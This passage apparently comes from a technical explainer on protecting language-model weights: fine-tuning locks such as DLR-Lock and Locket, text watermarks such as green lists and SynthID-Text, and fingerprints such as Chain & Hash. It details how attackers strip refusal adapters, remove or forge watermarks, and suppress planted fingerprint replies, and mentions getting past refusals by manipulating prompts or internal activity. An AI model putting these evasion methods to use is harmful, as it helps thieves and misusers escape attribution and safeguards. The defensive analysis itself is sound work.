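Changing the learning rate or training for longer didn't defeat the lock. Wang, Li and colleagues also argue that an attacker can't find the mask from the gradients, because the gradients of trained and frozen weights overlap in value. But their graph leaves out gradients near zero, which they say belong mostly to frozen weights and which may be the attacker's best clue. The random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, must also stay secret. The experiments used 42, a very common choice. An attacker who guessed the seed and had the same software could regenerate the starting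 weights and see which ones had never changed.

### Making training expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues' own method, DLR-Lock, relies on a difference between running a network and training it. When a network runs, it can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. Training needs those results again to work out how to adjust the weights, so it has to store or recompute them.

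The owner replaces each feed-forward block, a part of the network that processes every token separately, with a long chain of thin layers. Each layer computes

h_{i+1} = h_i + α_i · U_i σ(V_i · norm(h_i))

where h_i is the list of d numbers entering the layer, norm rescales the list, V_i compresses it to r numbers, σ is a non-linear step, U_i expands the result back to d numbers, and α_i is a learned scale. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, d is 1,024 and r is 32. The two matrices then have about 65,500 weights, compared with 9.4 million in the original block, so a chain of 141 layers fits in the same space. The owner first trains each chain to imitate the block it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions.

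For a batch of 8,192 tokens, an attacker has to store roughly

8,192 tokens × 28 blocks × 141 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 66 gigabytes

even if they freeze the chains and train only other parts of the model. In Sakamoto and colleagues' tests, this exhausted an 80-gigabyte chip. The attacker can save memory by recomputing results, which adds about a third to the arithmetic.

The next table compares a locked model of about 8 billion weights with its unlocked original. Sakamoto and colleagues trained the original from scratch, then made the locked version from it using the same collection of text.

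| Fine-tuning task | Tokens needed for the same result | Time needed for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.4 times as many | 40 times as long |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.6 times | 28 times |
| Source code | 1.6 times | 27 times |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.9 times | 15 times |

The times are upper limits, because the attacker could use better software. On the Wikipedia articles, the extra arithmetic alone accounts for a factor of about 3.1. On most tasks, the locked model also never became as good as the fine-tuned original, but on source code the two ended up about equal.

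The long chains may not explain that loss of quality. When Sakamoto and colleagues replaced each block with a single wide layer, fine-tuning stopped improving the model at about the same level as with 142 thin layers. They attribute this limit to the change of architecture. The replacement parts may instead be a worse starting point, since they learned from far less data than the originals. Longer chains take more memory and time but don't seem to determine how good the attacker's model can get.

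The lock also lowers the model's quality for its owner. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 40.3 to 36.8 percent and Qwen3-8B from 73.0 to 58.1 percent. Sakamoto and colleagues expect that training the chains more would narrow the gap. Their own models lost much less on other tests, but those models score close to guessing on MMLU, so their results don't show whether the gap there would narrow.

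DLR-Lock has no key. To authorise someone to fine-tune the model cheaply, the owner would have to give them the original weights.

LoRA didn't get around the lock, because the training signal still has to pass through every chain. The most effective attack tested reverses the locking by training ordinary blocks to imitate the chains. For Qwen3-0.6B, this took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, slightly more than locking the model and about 50 times as many as one fine-tuning run. The recovered model was still improving at that point, so a full recovery would take more operations.

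Fifty times the compute is only about five hours on one chip running at 400 trillion operations a second. A larger model would take longer, but one person could do the work and share the result, and everyone else could then fine-tune with the usual amount of compute. In these tests, an attacker could also have downloaded the original Qwen3, so the lock is useful only for a model whose unlocked version has never been public.

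### Selling abilities separately

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) considers a more commercial use, in which a chatbot company gives everyone the same model but charges separately for features such as mathematics or programming. Training a separate model for every combination of four features would take 15 models. Locket instead trains one adapter for each feature, which makes the model refuse requests for that feature. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapters for every feature the customer hasn't paid for.

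To make the refusals harder to evade, He and colleagues train the model to refuse even while they disturb its internal activity in whatever way would most encourage it to answer. The refusals became so strong that several adapters together could make the model refuse everything. They therefore cap the combined strength of the adapters in each layer at a fraction of the strongest adapter's strength. If the strongest adapter has a strength of 3 and the fraction is 0.8, the cap is 2.4, so the server multiplies a combination with a strength of 6 by 0.4.

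He and colleagues tested Locket mainly on three models of 7 or 8 billion weights, with four features: mathematics, database queries, summarising and general knowledge. The models refused every ordinary request for a locked feature. Automated searches for prompts that evade the lock succeeded at most 5 percent of the time, compared with up to 97 percent for a password lock they built for comparison. Scores on the unlocked features fell by at most 7 percentage points, but that can still be a large loss. With database queries and general knowledge locked, Llama-3-8B's mathematics score fell by a quarter, from 28 to 21 percent.

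All of this assumes the company holds the weights and customers can only send prompts. He and colleagues consider an attacker who has an identical local copy, but only uses it to develop prompts to send to the server. Someone with that copy could instead remove the adapter, which takes 0.02 seconds, and use the feature directly. If the company had merged the adapter into the weights, an attacker could try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, as with password-locked models. He and colleagues rule out this attack only because their customers don't have the weights.

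In the earlier example, the hospital's private adapter still gives some protection if the file leaks, because the adapter contains the ability. Locket's adapters contain only refusals, so a thief can leave them out without losing any abilities.

### Encrypting the neurons behind a task

*SECNEURON* instead assumes that the customer has the model file and may try to misuse it. The owner encrypts the model once and gives each customer keys only for the tasks they are allowed to use it for. A hospital, for example, might get keys for medical questions but not for programming.

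The owner first has to find the neurons that each task depends on. If I(t, n) is the average activity of neuron n on task t, the neuron's score for that task is

S(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ · (its highest average activity on any other task)

The penalty λ lowers a neuron's score for one task according to how active the neuron is on the others. If a neuron has an activity of 5 on programming and 1 on medicine, and λ is 0.5, it scores 4.5 for programming and −1.5 for medicine. Some neurons serve several tasks, and a key for any of those tasks decrypts them. The customer's software removes the neurons it can't decrypt. To unlock another ability in OPT-6.7B, an open model, the owner sends 694 bytes instead of a new 6.4-gigabyte file.

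Without any keys, the tested models predicted the next token with 0 percent accuracy. With some keys, the results varied more. Locking medical questions lowered OPT-6.7B's accuracy on that task from 47.2 to 25.7 percent and hardly affected the other tasks. In Gemma-2-27B, locking medicine and programming together lowered programming accuracy from 82.0 to 50.8 percent. Next-token accuracy is hard to interpret for code because much of any program is predictable. In one example, a model with programming locked still predicted more than 35 percent of tokens correctly but produced no meaningful code.

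The encryption protects a leaked file well if the thief has no keys. It protects much less against a customer with some keys, who already has a working model with a small part missing. *SECNEURON* says that recovering a locked ability would require a search through 2¹²⁸ possible keys, but this applies only to recovering the original neurons. As with AdaLoc, the attacker may be able to train replacements, and the security analysis covers only attempts to break or combine keys. Customers who together hold all the keys can also rebuild the whole model, and the encryption doesn't make a customer delete neurons they have already decrypted. The paper suggests adding a TEE to deal with some of these problems.

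### A leaked model that answers every prompt

Suppose a company locks an 8-billion-parameter model with DLR-Lock and its weights leak. The locked model still answers every prompt. Three people download it. One wants to run a cheap chatbot, another wants help writing malware, and the third wants to train it on a hospital's billing codes.

The first two can start at once. In Sakamoto and colleagues' tests, the lock made Qwen3-8B only 22 percent slower at processing a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, and they have published the software that achieves this speed. The lock doesn't restrict the chatbot operator or the malware writer, so neither needs any effort to get around it.

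The third person does need more computing time. If fine-tuning the original would take 10 hours on one chip, a factor of 27 makes it 270 hours, which might stop a hobbyist but probably not a company. But because the model still answers prompts, this person can also avoid fine-tuning it. They can put examples of billing codes in the prompt, or have the model write training examples and use them to fine-tune an unlocked public model, as the Stanford team did with Alpaca. Sakamoto and colleagues assume that the attacker can't afford to distil a comparable model, but copying one narrow skill costs much less.

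If the model had refused the malware writer, a fine-tuning lock would have made it harder to train the refusals away. But there are easier ways to get past refusals. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open models, including some built to withstand harmful training, and got many more harmful answers by manipulating prompts or the models' internal activity, without changing any weights.

The owner could also combine this lock with a secret phrase that the prompt must contain before the model will answer. The lock would multiply the cost of fine-tuning the model to answer without the phrase, so the protection would depend on how high that cost was to begin with. Greenblatt and colleagues often restored most of a password-locked model's ability by training it on a single demonstration, and even 40 times the cost of such a short training run is very little.

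A fine-tuning lock is most useful when the thief wants something the model hasn't learned. If a developer leaves dangerous biology out of the training data, the thief can't get detailed knowledge of it through prompting alone and has to supply it. The lock makes it harder to do this by fine-tuning, but the thief can still paste the relevant documents into the prompt.

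## Watermarking what the model produces

An output watermark leaves a hidden signal in what a model produces but, unlike a lock, is not meant to stop people from using a copied model. In their survey of protections for image and video models, Shi and colleagues class locks as access control and watermarks as a way to attribute content after it is produced.

"Watermark" can also mean an ownership mark in the model itself, such as a secret question that only the owner's model answers in a particular way. The owner has to query the suspect model to find this mark. An output watermark is in the text, so the owner can look for it in an essay or on a web page without access to the model that produced it.

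### Favouring part of the vocabulary

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the method on which much later work builds. The software that runs the model does three things before it picks each token:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list.
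3. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, then picks a token in the usual way.

Suppose two words are equally likely and only one is green. With δ = 2, the odds of the green word rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability goes from 50 to 88 percent. If the red word instead starts at 99 percent and the green one at 1 percent, the green word's probability rises only to about 7 percent. The watermark therefore shows up mostly where several words are plausible, and "Obama" still nearly always follows "Barack".

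The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list for each token in a text and counts how many tokens are green. For a text of T tokens with G green ones, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

This is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the count expected in unmarked text. If γ is 0.5, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If the detector finds 130, then

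z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24

Chance alone would produce a score this high in about one text in 90,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which gives about 3 false alarms per 100,000 texts. In their test on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, watermarked texts of 200 tokens had 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of them. The texts it missed were mainly ones that gave the model few choices, such as passages the model had memorised.

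False alarms can be more common than the formula implies. The formula treats tokens as independent, but a repeated pair of tokens gets the same colour every time, so a repetitive human text can score highly by accident. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that the z-score gives more false positives in practice than in theory, and draws the green lists slightly differently to allow an exact test.

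### SynthID-Text and where it runs

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses words by tournament. Suppose the software draws four candidates from the model's probabilities: "overcast", "grey", "windy" and "grey" again. The key and the last few tokens determine each word's score, 0 or 1, for each round, and the software breaks ties at random. In the first round, "overcast" (1) beats "grey" (0), and "windy" (1) beats the other "grey" (0). In the second round, which uses new scores, "windy" (1) beats "overcast" (0), so the software writes "windy".

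The detector recomputes the scores of the words in a text, which average about 0.5 in ordinary text and more in marked text. Likely words enter the tournament more often, so across many keys each word still wins about as often as it would be chosen under the model's probabilities. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), if the same few tokens come up again, the software picks the next word without the watermark.

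Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini models and has released it as open source, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of it. Anthropic started with models launched from 2 August 2026 and has since added the watermark to many older ones. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Short passages, bare facts and code can carry little of the watermark because the model has few free choices there.

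SynthID also uses other techniques to mark images, video and audio. It had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to PPC Land. A public detector can check these media, including files from partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

Without the key, outsiders have trouble telling whether a model watermarks its text. Desyatirikov asked Claude Fable 5.1 to copy a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark should make the choice depend on the digits. Ten versions of this test found no such dependence, although Anthropic had said that the model was watermarked. A redesigned test found a shift of 0.57, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, unevenly across the digits, and an unwatermarked Qwen model showed a shift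 of 0.59 in a similar test, so Desyatirikov called the result inconclusive. When Anthropic later watermarked the other two Claude models, one developed a shift as large as Fable's, which supports the watermark as the explanation for Fable's shift.

### Running leaked weights with other software

Both methods act after the network has computed its scores, so the weights are the same with or without the watermark. Ordinary software for running models has no watermarking step, so someone who uses it to run a leaked copy gets unmarked text. They don't have to find and delete a check, as an attacker would with the signature-checking program.

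The same would apply to a stolen copy of Claude. Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between words, and a thief would use a different source. Anthropic has not described a separate watermark in the weights.

An owner who wants leaked copies to produce watermarked text has to build a preference for certain words into the weights. In 2024 Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford did this by distillation, training a student model on text from a watermarked teacher until the student favoured the same words without special software.

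In the same year, Miranda Christ and colleagues proposed a scheme that needs less computation. It adds a small, fixed random number to each token's score in the last layer, so the model always slightly favours the same words. They proved that an attacker can't remove the mark without damaging the text, given certain assumptions about what the attacker knows. Those assumptions may not hold. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) point out in *OpenStamp* that attackers can work out a preference that never varies. *OpenMarkX* (2025) adds that many open models have no such constants in the last layer, so an attacker would recognise them as an addition and delete them.

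OpenStamp hides its mark inside the last layer's existing matrix W. The owner publishes W + ΔW in its place, and for an internal state h the scores become

(W + ΔW) · h = W · h + ΔW · h

The added term works like δ in the green-list method, but the green list depends on the meaning of the text so far instead of the previous token. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a paraphrase should keep more of the mark. To test a text, the owner measures how much more probable each token is under the marked model than under the original. A token with a probability of 0.3 under the marked model and 0.2 under the original contributes log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, and the detector averages these values over the text.

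At a false positive rate of 1 percent, OpenStamp detected at least 99 percent of marked text from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. On one of the datasets compared, watermarks learned by distillation had average detection rates of 89 and 98 percent for the two models, respectively. GaussMark, which adds random noise to some of the weights, had rates of 64 and 40 percent.

The owner must keep the original W secret, since anyone who has it can put it back. Bakshi and colleagues therefore say the method can't protect a model whose original weights are public. A thief without the original could try to retrain only the last layer, a small part of the model, on ordinary text.

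### After fine-tuning, quantisation and merging

People who download a model often change it, which can erase a watermark even if they don't know it is there. Bakshi and colleagues cite Gloaguen and colleagues, who found in 2025 that no existing watermark for open models stayed detectable after common changes such as quantisation, pruning, merging and fine-tuning. Quantisation is probably the easiest of these to survive, because careful rounding changes a model's scores much less than long fine-tuning does. Bakshi and colleagues report that OpenStamp is harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier watermarks.

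*OpenMarkX* gives figures for fine-tuning, with the detector set to flag 5 percent of unmarked text by mistake.

| Fine-tuning steps | Marked text detected, *OpenMarkX* | Marked text detected, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70% | 48% |
| 1,500 | 37% | 23% |

A detection rate of 37 percent is far too low to judge a single text, but it may be enough to recognise a stolen model. Suppose the owner collects 100 answers from a suspect online service. An unmarked model should trigger about 5 detections, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The fine-tuned marked model should trigger about 37, and one marked with the best earlier method would trigger 23. The owner would first have to check the 5 percent false-positive rate on similar unmarked models, since Bakshi and colleagues note that scores like OpenStamp's vary with the source of the text.

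Another common change is merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, as hobbyists did with NovelAI's leaked image model. If someone averages a marked last layer with an unmarked one, a δ of 2 becomes 1, and the probability of the green word in the earlier example falls from 88 percent to 73. The loss can be worse when the mark is spread through the whole network. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that ordinary distilled watermarks disappear after merging. It proposes a training method that preserved the mark through repeated merges, merges with several fine-tuned models, and three merging methods.

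### Evidence that a rival trained on the answers

A student model can also learn a watermark unintentionally. If a rival trains a model on watermarked answers, that model may come to favour the same words as the original, and the original's owner can test for that preference. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues detected such training with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000 when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. That result required access to the suspect model's weights.

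An owner who can only query the suspect model needs more text, because the student usually learns a weaker preference than the teacher's. The formula for z gives how much text is needed to reach a score of 4 when half the vocabulary is green.

| Share of green tokens in the student's text | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 45 |
| 65% | 178 |
| 55% | 1,600 |
| 51% | 40,000 |

Forty thousand tokens is only about the length of a short novel, so even a faint trace may be detectable. But the owner has to exclude repeated phrases and compare the result with models that never saw the marked text, because a model that naturally uses certain words more often could also reach 51 percent.

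A rival can weaken the evidence by paraphrasing the answers before training on them. In 2025 Leyi Pan and colleagues removed inherited watermarks this way, and by cancelling the learned preference while the student generated text. The second method kept more of what the student had learned. A watermark is harder for a student to learn when its word choices depend on several previous tokens instead of one, so results for the simple green-list method may not apply to SynthID-Text.

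The distillation campaigns against Claude whose dates are known all took place before Anthropic began marking text, and some of what they sought was code, which carries little of the watermark. Even a clear positive result wouldn't show how a rival got the text, because it might have bought transcripts from a reseller or collected marked text that others had posted online.

### What a detection proves

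A high score is evidence that the marked model produced some of the text, but that evidence is weaker when marked text is rare. Suppose 1,000 texts in a million come from the model. A green-list detector with a threshold of 4 would flag about 984 of those 1,000 and about 30 others, so 97 percent of its detections would be right. A detector that catches 99 percent of marked text but has a false-positive rate of 1 percent would flag 990 of the 1,000 and about 9,990 others, so only 9 percent of its detections would be right.

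A correct detection doesn't show who ran the model. Anthropic's watermark carries no information about the user, and the company says it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. If a model's weights and its API's answers carry the same watermark, the owner can't tell from one text whether a thief or a paying customer produced it. A low detection score is even weaker evidence, because the text may be too short, may have been edited, or may come from an unmarked copy of the model.

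The watermark also doesn't prevent misuse. Someone using a leaked model to write malware gets the same help whether or not the output is watermarked, and if they keep the output to themselves, nobody else can check it for a watermark.

### Removing and forging a watermark

Light editing usually leaves some of the signal in place, while a complete rewrite removes it. The amount of editing needed depends on whether the attacker knows the green lists. A 200-token text with 160 green tokens has to lose 32 of them to fall below a z-score threshold of 4. Changing a token can turn it red and also change the list for the next token, so an attacker who knows the lists can remove two green tokens at a time and needs 16 changes. For an attacker who doesn't know the lists, the changed token and the next one each have a 50 percent chance of being green, down from 80 percent. Each change then removes 0.6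 green tokens on average, so the attacker needs about 53 changes.

Attackers can learn the lists by collecting many answers and noting which words follow others unusually often. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues reported that attackers could remove or forge several leading watermarks more than 80 percent of the time after spending less than $50 on queries. The lists are harder to learn if they depend on more of the preceding tokens, but each edit then disturbs the scores of more tokens, so the watermark is easier to damage.

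Forgery undermines the claim that a text came from a particular model. A forger could write something harmful, add the mark and blame the model's owner. Often forgery is unnecessary, because a person can get marked text by asking the real model to translate or rewrite their own. If the watermark is in published weights, anyone with the file can produce marked text.

### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

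In 2023 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued that no watermark can withstand every attacker who wants to keep the quality of the text. They assume three things:

1. The attacker can tell whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long series of them can lead from one good answer to almost any other.
3. The detector rarely flags unmarked text, so only a small share of all good answers would count as marked.

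The attacker makes one change after another and undoes any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers, so by the third assumption it probably isn't marked. The attacker doesn't need the key or the weights. Zhang and colleagues carried out the attack on several existing watermarks. Proofs that a watermark survives a limited number of edits don't contradict this result, because this attacker can make unlimited edits.

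The second assumption is the easiest to question, because small changes may never turn a long, tightly reasoned answer into a very different one without making it worse along the way. The attack also takes many rounds of rewriting and checking, usually with other language models, and someone with a good enough unmarked model could use it to write the text from the start. A thief who runs a service on leaked weights would have to process nearly every answer this way, because the owner can pool hundreds of them to detect the watermark. These limits don't make a strong watermark possible for a single text, but a weaker one can still be detected in text from people who don't try to remove it, and they may be the majority.

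### Legal duties to mark outputs

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to give their output machine-readable marks and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission, the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes.

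Companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Signatories agree to put an invisible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, the length in the worked example above. Because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks, the code lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts for now.

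European Commission guidelines (2026) exempt source code and an AI agent's intermediate reasoning, so the law doesn't require marks on much of the output that distillers want most.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the EU's rules, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content since September 2025. Metadata is easier to lose than a watermark because it isn't carried over when someone copies text or takes a screenshot.

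The EU's duty to mark output applies to systems such as chatbots, including open-source ones, but a developer who releases only a model's weights doesn't have to build a mark into them. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft of the code suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded during training. The final code only encourages developers to put watermarks in their models, and a watermark in the sampling software is enough to comply. Someone who used stolen weights to offer a public chatbot in the EU would also have to mark its output, but a person who has stolen a model may ignore that duty.

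## Fingerprinting a model to recognise a copy

Fingerprinting is used to check whether a suspect model is a copy or descendant of the owner's model, whereas an output watermark can show that a model wrote a text. Fingerprinting needs a trait that altered copies keep and independently trained models lack.

Some identifying traits arise naturally in training, and owners plant others. The owner can look for either kind by reading the suspect model's weights (a white-box check) or by sending it questions (a black-box check). Someone who runs a stolen model as a business usually offers only an API, so the owner often has to rely on black-box checks.

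| | Check of the weights | Check through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Natural trait | Compare the two models' weights or internal activity | Find inputs that get an odd reply from this model but not from others |
| Planted trait | Read a hidden code from the weights | Ask secret questions that have planted answers |

### Comparing weights and internal activity

Fine-tuning hardly changes the direction of a column of weights, which is why ArrowMatch could undo several disguises. It also lets an owner recognise a fine-tuned copy. Two random columns of 4,096 numbers are almost at right angles, with a cosine usually within 0.03 of zero. If hundreds of columns in a suspect model have a cosine above 0.99 with columns in the owner's model, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

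HuRef, a method from 2024, relies on this stability. It turns part of a model's weights into a picture that people can compare by eye, as Xiong, Wu and colleagues explain in *iSeal*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. REEF, from 2025, compares the two models' internal activity on the same inputs. If two sentences produce similar activity in the original, they should also do so in a copy. Reordering the neurons doesn't change these similarities, so it doesn't hide a copy from REEF.

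Both methods need the suspect's weights. Xiong and colleagues consider this impractical in lawsuits, because a false accuser could use the process to steal someone else's model.

### Disputes over a model's origin

On 1 January 2026, the head of a South Korean AI startup accused Upstage, another South Korean startup, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he found 96.8 percent similarity in some of the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the activity inside a network. If he was right, Upstage had broken the rules of a government project that required models trained from scratch.

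That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and often stay positive, so lists from unrelated models can point in nearly the same direction. For example, the cosine between (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.2) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 1.0) is 0.98. Subtracting the average of 1.05 from every number changes the cosine to −0.6, because one list tends to be high where the other is low.

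*solar vs glm*, an analysis from the accuser's company, later concluded that LayerNorm weights alone aren't enough to determine whether one model derives from another. It found a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and a model actually derived from it, and about 0.02 between GLM and an independent model. It recommended methods such as HuRef and REEF instead.

Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive responded by showing training logs and checkpoints to about 70 industry and government officials on 2 January, with about 2,000 people watching online. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute ended within days with a public apology and technical verification. An honest developer can keep a record of the whole training run, which is much harder to dismiss than a similarity score.

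An earlier dispute ended less clearly. Huawei released its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025, and a group called HonestAGI soon accused it of reusing Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The Decoder reports that the accusation rested mainly on similar distributions of attention weights. This is weaker evidence than matching individual columns, since very different sets of weights can have the same distribution. Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The company said it had trained the model from scratch on its own chips. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives.

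Users can also expose a copy just by questioning the model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama3-V, a 2024 model that its developers withdrew after users showed that it came from a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. One clue was that both could read ancient characters on bamboo slips, an ability the Chinese team had trained with unpublished data. The two models also made similar mistakes.

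### Marks written into the weights

An owner who doesn't want to depend on a model's natural traits can write a code into its weights. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, AAAI 2026) proposes a way to do this, called NeuralMark. The owner hashes a secret key to get a mark of 256 ones and zeros. The mark also determines which weights will carry it. The owner lays it repeatedly along a list of weights and selects only those that line up with a 1.

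For example, an owner with the mark 1010 keeps weights 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. A thief trying to overwrite it with 0110 would use weights 2, 3, 6, 7 and so on, leaving half of the owner's weights untouched. More rounds of selection usually reduce the overlap further. The owner then trains the model so that averages of the chosen weights, combined with the key, reproduce the mark.

The owner checks a suspected copy by extracting 256 bits and comparing them with the mark. A random guess gets about 128 right. Yao and colleagues require at least 88.29 percent, or 227 bits, to match, and calculate that a forged key has less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of reaching that. The mark hardly changed accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 76.34 percent with it and 76.23 percent without it. The largest language model they tested was a medium-sized GPT-2, so the results are weak evidence about models with billions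 of weights. A thief could reorder the neurons, which would put the marked weights in the wrong places, but the owner may be able to restore the order by matching columns with the original.

Sutton and colleagues reuse the detector from their lock for a mark they call a stain, but the detector responds to a whole secret image instead of a patch. The stain can carry a message in the signs of the detector's weights or in the signs of the model's activity when it processes the image. It can also make the model misclassify the secret image as a chosen class, which the owner can check through an API. In one version, the owner adds the detector to a working neuron, so an attacker who prunes idle neurons won't remove it.

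In tests, no natural image triggered the detector more strongly than the secret image. But the paper's formula guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is below about 4.3 percent after 2,000 test inputs without a false alarm, and below about 0.5 percent after 200,000.

### Secret questions with planted answers

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, plant a fingerprint in a language model as follows:

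1. The owner writes ten secret questions. They can be strings of random tokens or unusual questions in ordinary language.
2. The owner lists 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
3. For each question, the owner hashes the question together with the full lists of questions and replies. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, picks the reply.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model to give these replies and to keep answering other questions as before. The training examples include random tokens around the questions and varied system prompts.
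5. To test a suspect, the owner asks all ten questions and claims a match if at least two replies are right.

Without the varied system prompts, an instruction to answer like a pirate made the fingerprint fail completely in all the models tested.

Suppose an unrelated model gives the planted reply to any one question with probability p. If matches on different questions are independent, the chance of at least two matches in ten is

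1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

Russinovich and colleagues set p, the probability that any one response matches by chance, at 0.001, which is higher than they measured on any of four models before planting the fingerprint. Subtracting the probabilities of no matches and exactly one match gives the chance of at least two: 1 − 0.990045 − 0.009910, or about 0.000045, roughly 1 in 22,000. Requiring only one match would raise the chance to about 1 in 100, and requiring three would lower it to about 1 in 8 million.

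Independence is a strong assumption, since a model that tends to start with "Sure" may do so for several questions. In an extreme case where the questions fall into five pairs and a match on one always brings a match on the other question in the pair, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 200. Even with independence, an owner who tests 100,000 unrelated models should expect four or five false matches, so a match found by such a search needs a second test with new questions.

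### How well planted answers survive changes

Russinovich and colleagues found that rounding the weights to eight bits weakened the fingerprint by less than 2.5 percent, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also reports that its fingerprints survive quantisation. The evidence on fine-tuning and merging is contradictory. The table compares Chain & Hash with an older method, Instructional Fingerprinting, which trains a model to "decrypt" strange strings of characters.

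| Test | Chain & Hash | Instructional Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Russinovich and colleagues | Survives in most cases | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning, *KinGuard* | Erased | Unreliable |
| Fine-tuning, *DNF* | 0% of answers left | 100% left |
| Merging, *KinGuard* | Quickly erased | Quickly erased |
| Merging, *DNF* | Largely gone at about an even mix | Much more robust |

*KinGuard* (2026) and *DNF* (2026) used different models and training data, and *DNF* (which calls the method HashChain) attributes the method's failure to questions in ordinary language. Another explanation may be that the two papers left out some of the random padding and varied prompts that Russinovich and colleagues used. All these papers propose a fingerprint of their own, so none is a neutral test. An owner would have to test its own fingerprint on its own model. A fingerprint that survives one kind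 of change may not survive another. *ForgetMark* (2026) plants its fingerprint by making a model forget certain answers. This fingerprint resists merging but fades as further training brings the answers back.

A thief can also try to remove a fingerprint. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes MEraser, which fine-tunes the model on mismatched questions and answers to break the planted links, then on clean data to repair the damage. The paper's own attack combines several models and uses only next words that are plausible under all of them. This excludes a planted reply, which is likely under only one model.

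### A host that hides the fingerprint

Nasery and colleagues showed that a thief may not need to change a model's weights to evade fingerprinting. They tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host that knows how each scheme works but not its secret questions. The host could avoid every planted reply in eight of the schemes, and 94 and 65 percent of them in the other two.

A host can easily suppress planted replies because the model assigns them unusually high probability. If the most likely first tokens are "Absolutely", "absolutely" and "The", the host can skip the first two and get an ordinary answer. Doing this for every question would make the service worse, so the host does it mainly when the model's confidence is suspiciously high. Most of these attacks reduce the model's usefulness by less than 10 percent. Other fingerprints use strange-looking questions, and the host can refuse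 any input to which a small language model assigns a very low probability.

The tests covered models of about 1 to 8 billion weights and measured the attack's success as the share of planted replies it suppressed. However, an owner needs only a few planted replies to recognise a copy. Against a Chain & Hash model with 128 questions, the attack suppressed 95 percent of replies when the owner accepted the planted reply anywhere in the answer, leaving about six matches. If an unrelated model had a probability of p = 0.001 of matching on each question, it would produce six or more matches less than once in 100 million tests, though p may be higher under this looser check.

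The fingerprint with the 65 percent figure is a statistical watermark that appears only in the model's answers on one subject, such as health. Nasery and colleagues found it the most secure of the ten because it doesn't rely on a memorised reply and the owner can combine evidence from many answers.

A cruder way to hide a fingerprint is to have another model rewrite every answer. When Russinovich and colleagues did this, two of their ten planted replies survived, just enough for a match. If each reply has a 20 percent chance of surviving, at least two of the ten will survive about 62 percent of the time.

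### Encrypted fingerprints

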